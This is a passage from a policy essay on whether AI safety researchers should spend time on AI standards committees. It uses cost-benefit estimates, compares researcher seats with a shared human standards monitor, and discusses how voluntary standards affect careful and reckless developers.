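Only the costs are easy to fill in. The value of p includes only the extra chance that comes from the researcher's own effort, because someone else might have raised the same point anyway. It also depends on timing. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if the enquiry vote on one of the delayed AI standards succeeds and the formal vote is skipped, the committee will deal with public comments in the next version. For such a comment,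 p is close to zero in the first edition, however good the argument. Comments have a better chance shortly before the enquiry, when the working groups see each draft for "final comments", but only members can comment then.

Adoption varies just as much. Companies have a strong reason to follow a harmonised standard that the EU has cited, but the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described low adoption of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. They also worried that a certificate for a language model could soon lose its value because the model keeps changing.

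V is the hardest to estimate, and nobody appears to have put a figure on the value of any clause in an AI standard. A researcher can instead use the rule to work out how valuable the change would have to be to justify taking part. If the answer is $700,000 for a definition that two companies might read, the time is better spent on research.

### Four researchers or one monitor

The same reasoning applies to Cihon's proposal that AI developers employ standards monitors. Suppose, for illustration, that a company sends four researchers to committees for five hours a week each, 46 weeks a year. That takes 920 research hours a year. If the company instead hired one full-time monitor, who worked 1,800 hours a year and consulted eight researchers for six hours each, it would use 48 research hours and free the other 872.

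The company is using 1,800 monitor hours to get back 872 research hours, so the monitor is worthwhile only if a research hour is worth more than about 2.06 monitor hours. At the salary OpenAI advertised for its agent standards specialist, a monitor hour costs $95 to $156 before equity and overheads, so a research hour would have to be worth more than roughly $196 to $321.

Using a monitor is much more worthwhile when the monitor replaces more researchers. Eight seats would take up 1,840 research hours. If the monitor takes up 96 hours of researchers' time, the company frees 1,744 hours, and the threshold falls to about 1.03. Few companies need eight safety researchers on standards committees, but several companies together might, which is a reason to share a monitor through a body like the Frontier Model Forum.

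One monitor can cover only so many seats. With four seats, the monitor has 450 hours a year for each, about twice what a researcher spent. With eight, it is 225 hours, nearly the same as a researcher spent. With twelve, it would be 150, and the threshold would fall to 0.69 mainly because the monitor was doing less of the work. The limit doesn't apply when several seats are on the same committee, since one person can then read the draft once for everybody.

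If the company hires a safety researcher as the monitor, that person's hours are research hours too, so the ratio is 1, which is below the threshold for four seats and just below the threshold for eight. On hours alone, the plan then works only if the monitor is good at standards work and would not otherwise be doing equally valuable safety research. Membership fees barely affect the result, because one INCITS fee covers everyone the company sends.

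### What the monitor can't replace

The calculation so far assumes that one monitor achieves as much as four researchers. If a research hour is worth three monitor hours, replacing the four researchers with one monitor saves the equivalent of 816 monitor hours a year. The company is worse off if the influence it loses is worth more than that.

The most likely loss is technical judgement, because a monitor may overlook a passage that a safety researcher would question. The eight researchers can't comment on passages they haven't seen, and six hours a year each is enough time to answer questions but hardly enough to look for problems.

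The other concern is standing. Hennessy and Mügge found that influence in working groups often depends on individuals' reputations and how hard they push. A Commission policymaker told them that substance and knowledge win arguments in standard-setting, not political pressure. If so, a well-known safety researcher has an advantage that they can't pass on to the monitor in a briefing note. When another member raises an unexpected objection, the monitor may have to promise an answer next month, and the group may have moved on by then.

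But researchers lose arguments too, for other reasons. Ingvarson watched experienced members close a discussion by claiming that another body had already covered the topic, even when this wasn't entirely true. Many participants didn't know the formal or informal rules well, and he reports that experienced members sometimes deliberately took advantage of this. A brilliant newcomer might withdraw the point, but a monitor who had followed both bodies for years would know the claim was false.

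His evidence comes from online meetings on a subject with less money at stake than AI, so the tactics on an AI committee could be rougher. The evidence suggests a mixed arrangement, in which the monitor attends throughout and a researcher joins for the few clauses that need one. In the illustrative case, the company could have one researcher spend another 100 hours on this, which would leave 772 hours free and raise the threshold from 2.06 to about 2.33.

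### Careful and careless developers

Sceptics doubt the assumption above that a better standard is a benefit. They argue that a developer of very powerful AI would have to go well beyond any standard to be safe, so the paperwork for clause 23(d) only takes its safety staff away from the real problem, while a reckless competitor ignores the standard and gets ahead. On this view V can be negative, and a researcher who spends a year on the text has lost that year and may also have made things worse.

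One reply is that the leading companies are rich and closely watched, so they will want to be seen following good practice. Most of the leading Western developers signed the EU code, which gives this some support, but Meta refused and faced no obvious consequences. Defenders also cite the shared protocols that made the web work, but companies had good reason to follow those network standards anyway.

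O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to make the important measures compulsory is a better answer. A legal duty applies even to reckless companies, at least within the country that enforces it. The researchers would also keep compliance costs low, for instance with how-to guides, and would not let a company conclude that its system is safe just because it meets the standards. They add that careful developers benefit because American law gives genuine standard-setting special antitrust protection, so competitors can work together on safety standards with less legal risk.

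Cihon considered a related worry, that standards make AI development more efficient and so speed up a race in which nobody can risk being cautious. He replied that standards bodies would write the efficiency standards anyway. Safety researchers who stay away don't slow the race, and they leave nobody on the committee to argue for safety rules. He also thought that a public commitment to a standard would let rival laboratories learn something about each other's practices without revealing their research, which could make them less afraid of being overtaken. This works only if someone checks that the laboratories keep the commitment, because a reckless company can sign one too.

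These replies work for standards that a law will enforce, but much less well for voluntary ones. For a safety standard, the a in the rule should therefore be the chance that developers who would otherwise do worse will adopt it. If only careful developers adopt it, V is whatever they gain from a common method, minus the hours their safety staff spend on compliance. INCITS project 594, on frontier AI risks, could have either outcome. It may add only modest work for companies that already have their own frameworks, but a company without one could ignore the standard unless a state or a large customer insisted on it.
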